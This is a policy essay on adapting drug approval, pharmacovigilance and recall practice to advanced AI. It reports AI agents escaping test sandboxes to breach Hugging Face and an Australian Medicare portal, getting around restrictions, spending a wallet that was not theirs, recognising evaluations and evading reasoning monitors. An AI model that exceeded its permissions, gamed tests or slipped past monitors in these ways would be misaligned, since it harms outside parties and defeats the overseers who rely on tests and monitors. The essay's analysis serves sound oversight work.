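Carpenter and Ezell examine whether drug-style approval could work for the most advanced AI models. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A firm tests the way the regulator wants because its product can be refused, and a firm that will need approval for its next product has a reason to behave well with the current one.

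The approach depends on knowing what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. People can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A model can also pose a risk before it is released, because thieves could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf poses little danger. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs.

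Drug regulators also know fairly well where to look for harm. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability. With AI, people may be able to name a possible disaster but not say how likely it is, and they may not think of others. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they warn against adopting the most restrictive rule merely because somebody can imagine a horrific outcome.

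A model developed under lax rules in one country can harm people in another, so common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines. Countries will not necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once approved drugs more easily than the United States, but later moved towards the stricter American standards.

Enforcement would need staff as well as laws. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI. Large training runs need big data centres, which officials may be able to monitor. Monitoring would work less well if more efficient methods let many small groups build dangerous models.

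Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. In the 1930s it added review before sale, and in 1962 it began to require proof that a drug works. AI regulation could likewise begin with registration and the reporting of tests and incidents, and regulators could use what they learn to decide what an approval test should measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach may come too late if the worst harm comes early.

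Their objections apply less to a product with a narrow purpose. The maintenance agent has a known job, and the obvious way it could injure people is by muting real alarms, which anyone can count. A regulator could require approval for agents that control safety alarms without first solving the harder problem of approving the general model they run on.

Two research organisations have proposed borrowing more from the FDA. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, proposes approval gates at several points in a model's life, direct access to the model for regulators and independent evaluators, and fees from developers to pay for this oversight. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American AI Now Institute, is more cautious about copying the agency. The institute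 values the power to refuse a product mainly because it makes companies produce information they would otherwise never collect, and it stresses proof that a product does what its seller says.

AI Now's emphasis on benefit is an important addition to Ada's gates for people who neither buy nor sell the product. A regulator looking only at the level of risk might have approved xAI's picture-editing button because the risk per use seemed small. The decision would have been much easier if the regulator had also asked what benefit justified the risk to the people in the photographs.

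### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described a staged release that no regulator had required. The company gave some staff access to a model that can work on a problem alone for very long periods, and monitored what it did. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

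OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of its work. A new monitor evaluates the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. It can pause the work and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

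This is good evidence that a limited stage can reveal failures that tests miss, and that a company can stop and change course in response, but weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe. The replay used failures that the staff had already seen, and a model that no longer makes those mistakes may make others. OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks the model completed in the quiet weeks, so nobody else can work out what failure rate those weeks rule out. OpenAI also designed the tests, judged how serious the remaining failures were and decided to resume.

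The stage also failed to keep all the effects inside the company, because outsiders used the technique that the model had posted publicly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists incidents at several organisations in which AI systems went beyond their instructions during security tests, and some of those systems attacked real outside targets. People outside a company can therefore be harmed even while a model is only in internal use.

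OpenAI has since tightened its first stages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced evaluations that can block internal use, and that it restricted use for a period before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. A monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

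### Models that recognise tests

A stage is useful only if the system keeps behaving the same way afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

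OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's habit of reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. This is broader than behaving better because it knows it is in a safety test, since a model can metagame without ever deciding whether its situation is real. Testers usually look for both in the model's written reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without writing it down.

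The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most tests of whether they behave as people intend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes an unchanged score as a sign of decline.

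A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the outside tester Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5, an older model, showed awareness of being tested in 14% of samples. Across all scenarios, more awareness went with less deception, but there was no consistent link within individual scenarios, so differences between them could explain the pattern. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than in use.

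An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence that recognising a test causes a model to behave better. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The result is not conclusive, because altering a model's internals may disturb other things too. Apollo also tested the model and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

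A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a test can lose. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is harmful. A safe system always passes, and a harmful one that doesn't recognise the test fails 95% of the time. A harmful system recognises the test with probability a, and then it always passes. If h is the initial chance of harm, the chance that a system which passed is harmful is

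h[a + 0.05(1 − a)] ÷ (h[a + 0.05(1 − a)] + 1 − h)

| Chance that a harmful system recognises the test | Chance that a system which passed is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 30% |

More tests of the same kind may not help. If a harmful system has a 50% chance of being able to recognise all of them, a system that passes ten still has about an 18% chance of being harmful.

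The risk that a model will recognise a test is a good reason for limited release, because ordinary work gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But a closely monitored first stage may also give it clues, and the November card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour avoids this problem. If the maintenance agent has no way to mute a carbon monoxide alarm, it doesn't matter whether the agent thinks the alarm is a drill.

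### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah is widening the use of AI in medicine by reducing human review step by step. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

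The first stage is well designed because a physician can catch a mistake before the patient uses the product, so the state can learn from wrong prescriptions instead of injuries. But 100 patients is a small sample. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 50, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in the first 100. In that case, about eight of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it.

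Acne treatment is a sensible place to start, since most mistakes will cause a rash or have no effect. But doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy, so if the list includes one, a mistake could harm a third party, the fetus. A hundred acne patients may include very few who are pregnant, so the reviewers would need to examine those cases separately.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla twelve months of relief from certain rules and states that this is not an endorsement. Users and third parties who suffer physical harm keep any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. Permission ends after the twelve months unless the state agrees to extend it, which is a better default than the one Makena's maker had.

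An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters who reviews the AI's decisions. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, which are larger stages than Nolla's. After five months, physicians had mostly agreed with the system. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review and should finish it before relying on the company's figures to loosen supervision.

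### What each stage needs

The size of a stage should depend on how rare an injury its designers hope to detect. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 relevant cases without an injury, which a stage of 500 patients can't provide. The designers should then either find a way to observe mistakes that hurt nobody or admit that the stage will not show whether injuries are that rare.

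The maintenance agent's developer could let the agent recommend what to do about each alarm while caretakers keep making the decisions. With the earlier invented numbers, full use brings about 10,000 carbon monoxide alarms a day, so thirty days of recommendations in every building would cover about 300,000 of them without giving the agent control of any. The developer would still have to pay somebody to find out which alarms were real, and would not learn whether caretakers become careless once the agent takes over.

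Before a stage begins, the developer should set a stopping rule that defines what counts as a failure and how many failures end the stage. Suppose the developer counts each time the agent mutes an alarm and someone could have been injured as a result. An acceptable agent would average 0.2 of these failures during the stage, and a dangerous one would average three.

| Failures that end the stage | Chance of stopping an acceptable agent | Chance of stopping a dangerous agent |
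|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 95% |
| 2 | 2% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 58% |

Waiting for a second failure before stopping avoids many needless stops, but it lets four times as many dangerous agents through. When the harm is irreversible and stopping causes a delay of only a few weeks, one failure should be enough to stop. The developer should not be able to raise the number of failures required after the first one occurs, when it will be most tempted to do so.

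Someone other than the seller should decide whether the next stage begins. Outside testing helps, but it does not by itself take that decision away from the seller. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout.

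SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had found a weakness, and OpenAI had responded to it. But SecureBio had no power to delay the release if OpenAI had disagreed, or if four days had been too short to act on the final report.

The decision-maker also needs information from sources other than the seller, as the Cruise case showed. For the maintenance agent, a city safety office could receive alarm records directly from the buildings and ask hospitals about carbon monoxide poisonings. The office should decide in advance which changes would return the agent to an earlier stage. Replacing the model that interprets the alarms should do so, even if the developer keeps the same product name, but correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's messages need not.

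## Finding the harm after release

Rare injuries keep appearing for as long as people use a product, and somebody has to trace them to it. Drug regulators began doing this systematically after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, harmed thousands of babies before doctors found the cause. Britain opened a national reporting scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968. The methods of pharmacovigilance grew out of these schemes.

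### From a suspicion to a signal

Suppose a woman's skin turns yellow three weeks after she starts taking a new painkiller. Her doctor suspects the drug and tells the national regulator or the manufacturer. The doctor doesn't need proof, because a usable report needs only an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. In the United States, a manufacturer that hears of a serious reaction not listed on the drug's label has 15 days to report it to the regulator.

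Staff then code the report, translating it into standard terms. One doctor may write "jaundice", another "yellow eyes" and a third "liver failure", and a computer will not group these unless somebody has filed them all under liver injury. Staff also look for duplicates, because the patient, doctor and manufacturer may each have reported the same case.

The next step is to compare the drug with others in the database. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports about the painkiller mention liver injury, against 500 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

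(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 10% ÷ 0.5% = 20

The share of reports that involve liver injury is therefore 20 times as high for the painkiller as for the others. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least two counts as a signal if there are three or more reports and a statistical test suggests that the excess is not due to chance.

The ratio is calculated from reports and leaves out how many people took the drug, so it does not mean that the painkiller makes liver injury 20 times as likely. If doctors report 6% of cases, 20 reports represent about 333 injuries. That would be a risk of one in 30 if 10,000 patients took the drug and one in 30,000 if ten million did, but the ratio would be 20 in both cases.

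The ratio can also change while the danger stays the same. If a news story prompts 200 extra reports of headaches from the painkiller, liver injury's share falls to 20 of 400 reports and the ratio halves. If the comparison group includes an old drug with 5,000 reports, all of liver injury, the ratio falls to 1.9 and the signal disappears.

Assessors then read the individual cases. They check whether the injury began after the patient took the drug and whether anything else could explain it. Two of their best clues are that the patient recovers after stopping the drug and falls ill again after restarting it. They lose both clues when the harm is irreversible, because the patient can't recover and no doctor would repeat the dose. With software, a developer can rerun the case instead. If somebody has kept the sensor data from the night of the leak and the version of the maintenance agent that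 was running, its developer can feed that version the data and see whether it mutes the alarm again.

If the suspicion holds up, the regulator can add a warning to the label, write to doctors, require a further study, or suspend the drug's licence.

### Searching health records

Voluntary reports depend on someone suspecting that the drug caused harm. Regulators can also search health records, which include patients whose doctors did not make the connection. The FDA, for example, can run the same query on the databases of many American insurers and health systems at once.

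Suppose researchers find 100,000 patients who took the new painkiller and 100,000 similar patients who took an older one. If 30 in the first group and 10 in the second have liver failure, the new drug triples the risk and causes one extra case for every 5,000 patients. The reporting ratio can't provide this estimate of risk. The estimate may still be wrong if doctors gave the new drug to sicker people, and researchers can find only what the records contain. They also have to decide which harms to look for, whereas a doctor can report one that nobody was looking for.

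Records are most useful when the injury is common. Few doctors would suspect a painkiller when an older patient with arthritis has a heart attack. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with another painkiller, naproxen, but the manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo also showed the danger.

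David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues searched the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and also found a higher risk of serious heart disease among people taking rofecoxib. In 2005 they estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. The range is wide because they applied risks measured in trials to everyone who had taken the drug. Even the lower figure is very large for a drug that had passed every stage of approval.

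### How well the system has worked

Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The 6% in the examples is the remaining share. In some studies, doctors reported serious reactions more often, but many serious reactions still went unreported.

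Even after a death is reported, a harmful drug often stays on sale for years. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1950 and 2013 at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and another 15% within the second year. The other 47% stayed on sale for more than two years. The first death tended to be reported sooner for newer drugs, but the delay from that report to withdrawal did not get shorter in 60 years.

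Some of that delay may have been reasonable, because one death after a dose proves little. The study also includes only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how often a regulator was right to ignore a first report. But Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that faster investigation could have prevented some of the deaths. They mention a worm treatment, dithiazanine iodide, for which only two of eight deaths appeared in the medical literature, while the other six were in a company brochure.

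In 83% of the withdrawals, the evidence was case reports, which are accounts of individual patients. Randomised comparisons supported only eight withdrawals. Case reports are weak evidence by scientific standards, and researchers seldom strengthen them with later studies. Five medical journals described 63 suspected reactions in 1997, and 52 of these received no further detailed evaluation. Still, case reports were often the only evidence available, and many of the withdrawn drugs would have stayed on sale for longer if regulators had insisted on trials.

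Physicians wrote 76% of the published reports of deaths. A physician sees the injury, usually knows what the patient has taken, and has a professional reason to wonder whether the two are connected. No similar group is placed to notice harm from AI, because doctors rarely know what software was involved in an injury and the developer's engineers rarely see it.

### Injuries to people who never took the medicine

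Thalidomide injured people who had no choice about taking it. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its maker withdrew it there in November 1961. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with damage from it, many with severely shortened arms or legs. Such limbs are normally so rare that a few doctors could notice the increase in their own clinics, but it still took them four years.

The epilepsy drug valproate does damage that is harder to recognise. About one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a physical malformation, and 30 to 40% have developmental problems, such as late speech or poor memory. Doctors linked valproate to spina bifida in the early 1980s. Researchers took much longer to establish its effects on learning, partly because nobody can see a speech delay in a newborn. The prescription is also in the mother's medical record and the injury in the child's, so researchers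 can find the connection only if someone links the two records.

Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which a vaccinated baby can pass on. Very rarely, the virus regains its strength and paralyses someone, occasionally a parent who has changed the baby's nappies. In the United States, the vaccine caused about eight cases of paralysis a year in the 1980s and early 1990s, from millions of doses. Doctors could detect such a small number of cases because wild polio had gone from the country and laboratories could tell the vaccine virus from the wild virus. Even so, it took until 2000 for the country to switch completely to an injected vaccine, which can't spread.

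Each of these injuries left a clue even if the victim did not know about the product. The babies' limbs were very unusual, the mother and child had records that researchers could link, and the virus was identifiable. The maintenance agent leaves no distinctive sign in the people it injures, because carbon monoxide poisoning looks the same whether an agent, a caretaker or a flat battery silenced the alarm.

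### Why harm from AI is harder to trace

The woman in the flat does not know that software managed the alarm, so she can't report the software. Her brother may know that the building uses "smart maintenance" without knowing which company made the agent or which model it runs on. A drug's packet gives its name and batch number, but most decisions by AI agents come with no such identification.

Usually only the developer can count how often people use a system for a given task, and if anyone can download the model, even the developer can't. If a newspaper lists nine muted alarms, readers can't tell whether that is nine in a thousand uses or nine in a billion. The reporting ratio doesn't require these counts. An incident office could use it to check whether muted alarms make up an unusually large share of the reports about one agent, but only if the reports identified the product and described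 failures in standard terms.

They would also have to identify the version, because a developer may replace a model several times a year. Suppose eight reports of muted alarms concern four versions of the agent, two for each. If staff count a signal only when three reports concern the same version, they will find none. If they pool all eight, they may blame the current version for a fault the developer has already fixed. It is sensible to check both ways and keep old versions available for testing.

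The best evidence is in the logs, which the developer usually controls. Logs can make software easier to investigate than drugs, because they can show exactly what the agent received and did, and a developer can search millions of them for one kind of failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond. This method is promising for noticing harm to users, who tend to complain when something goes wrong. It is less likely to find harm to third parties, because the sleeping visitor never types a reply and the building manager may be pleased that the alarm has stopped.

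### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's records show that harm to outsiders can go unnoticed for months even when logs exist. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its models doing things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that did not belong to the testers.

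Outsiders can't tell from these 19 cases whether such behaviour is rare, because OpenAI chose what to publish and doesn't say how many comparable tasks there were.

The most serious case was the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that escaped their isolated test environment during cybersecurity evaluations in July and broke into the platform's systems, where they reached limited private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Activity on OpenAI's internal systems set off its own alarm three days later, and on 20 July staff linked that activity to the intrusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

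In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen models communicating without permission and reaching the internet. When the security team dealt with a related failure on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not understand what that behaviour meant, and the evaluations resumed. The detection lag therefore continued after the May observation.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is credible, but staff had improved the monitoring with hindsight, so it does not show how soon the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

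The breach of an Australian government website took even longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister presented to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The table uses Australian dates.

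| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have known of the breach; OpenAI had recorded it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
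| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | News of the breach made its way from that mailbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI told Forlini (*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026) that it did not notify the government earlier because it only learned of the breach in an August review. This explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the next 29. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

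The government was also slow, taking five days to confirm the weakness OpenAI had described. Its agencies had not detected the breach themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry will examine why.

The breach seems to have done little damage. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither side found evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. But the same delays would be disastrous with a more dangerous fault. At two injuries a day, the maintenance agent would injure 108 people in 54 days, and another 58 after the developer learned of the fault but before it warned anyone.

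Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said that the company's controls had been insufficient and that its models had improved faster than it expected (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented a large share of such incidents. If they are right, unexpectedly fast progress is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI could have taken those precautions at any time.

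The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches came from models in internal use, as did many of the other cases. A developer that started monitoring only at release would have missed them, so monitoring has to begin with the first test that could affect the outside world. Drug companies already monitor for harm before release. In the United States, the sponsor of a trial has seven days to tell the FDA about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

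OpenAI now also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some developers to report serious incidents, but only part of this legislation is in force.

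Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act a week before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the act now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Systems on sale by the relevant date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them.

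The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to have been postponed as well, though lawyers could dispute this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers three sections of the act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the August 2026 date. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the duty has nothing to apply to. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

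Under a separate duty in force since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code sets exact deadlines, and its signatories also promise updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. When OpenAI said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed this code.

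New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* compares the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents with California's 15-day deadline.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Deadline once the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
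| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so even the 72-hour rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. A company that rarely examines its logs will discover fewer incidents and therefore face fewer deadlines. Regulators could reduce the incentive not to look by requiring monitoring as well as reports, and by publishing both the date of each incident and the date the developer discovered it.

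The definitions leave gaps too. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably falls outside the definition. The muted alarm did lead to an injury, but a developer could argue that an agent that misreads a sensor is mistaken rather than out of control.

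Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. The office must review the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report may describe an unrepaired security flaw. But a building manager will not learn from a yearly summary without names that a particular agent should be switched off. The office could name the product and describe the failure as soon as doing so no longer helps an attacker.

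The reporting section of SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell the people they have harmed. If a Californian official had received a report about the Medicare portal, the Australian government might still have known nothing about it. Article 73 likewise requires reports to the authorities. A duty to warn identifiable victims directly would be simple to add.

Employees may know about dangers that their company does not report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law for making a vaguely defined group of employees, rather than the company, responsible for disclosing catastrophic dangers. Outside evaluators, who may see a model's failures before anyone else, get no protection from retaliation.

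### Reports from individuals

California lets developers and the public report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the form must ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. A visitor with brain damage, or her brother, could hardly answer either question. The office must also review reports from developers but is allowed to ignore those from the public. A portal meant for victims would ask what happened and where, and staff would identify the system.

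*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn from such reports even when each one proves little. The method checks, as reports arrive, whether any group appears in them more often than its share of the population would predict. In tests on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it found groups already known to be at higher risk, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them.

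Suppose 5% of the flats the maintenance agent covers have an old type of sensor, but 40% of the reports come from those flats. That is eight times their share, and a good reason to inspect the sensors. This comparison could mislead if tenants with old sensors were more likely to complain, so it requires some knowledge of who reports. It also can't help when nobody reports.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) is about the researchers and users who find flaws before anyone is hurt. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a central office that passes each report to every developer whose system may share the flaw. Sharing reports is especially valuable for AI because many products run on the same few models. If one company's maintenance agent misreads a sensor, other companies' agents may too.

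Under the voluntary scheme OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which will often involve third parties, have no fixed deadline, so the people who most urgently need a warning may wait longest. The company may issue a notice before it finishes investigating. Doing so whenever an outsider is affected would remove much of this problem.

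### Classifying incidents

Several organisations collect AI incidents from news stories and other public sources. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The distinction is useful, but the hazard category is very broad. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), for example, classes a company's warning about its future models as a hazard. If an agent mutes a real gas alarm and nobody is hurt only because the flat is empty, that near miss belongs in a different class from a press release about future risks.

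METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI agents, scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection, and finds elements of both in 25. These scores help researchers study why agents misbehave, but they don't measure harm. A model that lied about a spreadsheet and hurt nobody could score highly. The agent that muted the alarm would not appear in the list at all, because it made an honest mistake.

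A database meant to prevent irreversible harm should record at least who was injured, whether they had any connection with the product, whether the injury can be repaired, and whether other copies of the system share the fault. It should count near misses separately, because they reveal danger without anyone being hurt. Pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA for half a century. NASA cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

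News-based databases share the weaknesses of voluntary drug reports and have some of their own. Journalists cover famous companies more than obscure ones, and a surge in stories may mean only that editors have become interested. If a local paper reports the woman's injury as a gas accident, a search for AI incidents won't find it. To count such cases, somebody has to ask about software at the time of the injury. Fire crews who attend a carbon monoxide leak could ask the building manager what controlled the alarms and record the system's name and version in their report.

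## Stopping, recalling and showing that the fix works

Once somebody has traced an injury to a product, the seller or a regulator has to decide whether people should stop using it, what to change, and when they can safely use it again. Makers of medical devices have done this under formal rules for decades. Those rules are a useful model for AI, but they are much better for checking that a fix has reached the product than for checking that it works.

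### How a US device recall works

Under US medical device law, a recall can be a removal, which takes the device away from where people use it, or a correction, which repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects it on the spot. A software update is therefore normally a correction.

According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the manufacturer starts almost every recall itself. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a device that is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death, the agency can order it to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The agency can later extend that order to a recall, but rarely has to. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the agency within 10 working days of starting, and need not wait for the agency's comments before acting.

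FDA staff then consider what injuries have occurred, who is most at risk and how likely further harm is, and assign the recall to one of three classes.

| Class | Situation | Comparable fault in the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | It mutes real carbon monoxide alarms |
| II | Temporary or medically reversible harm, or only a remote probability of serious harm | It sets the hot water slightly too high, which causes minor scalds |
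| III | Harm to health is unlikely | It puts the wrong date on service records |

The recall classes only partly separate reversible from irreversible harm, because Class II covers both a likely rash and a remote chance of permanent brain damage. If a product is used enough, even a remote chance of injury can mean that people are injured every day.

In an FDA recall, the company writes to its direct customers to identify the product, explain the hazard and tell them what to do. Those customers pass the notice on to their own customers. Public warnings are for urgent cases in which other measures seem inadequate. The company then checks whether customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall plan, it may contact all of them, a share as small as 2%, or none. It usually reports progress every two to four weeks, and the FDA closes the recall when it can reasonably assume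 that the company has removed or corrected the products.

These closing checks show only whether the fix was delivered. The maintenance agent's developer could update every copy, get a confirmation from every building manager and close the recall, even if the updated agent still muted alarms. The recall notice also follows the chain of sales, so it would reach the building manager but not a tenant's visitor.

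### A recall that could not take the product back

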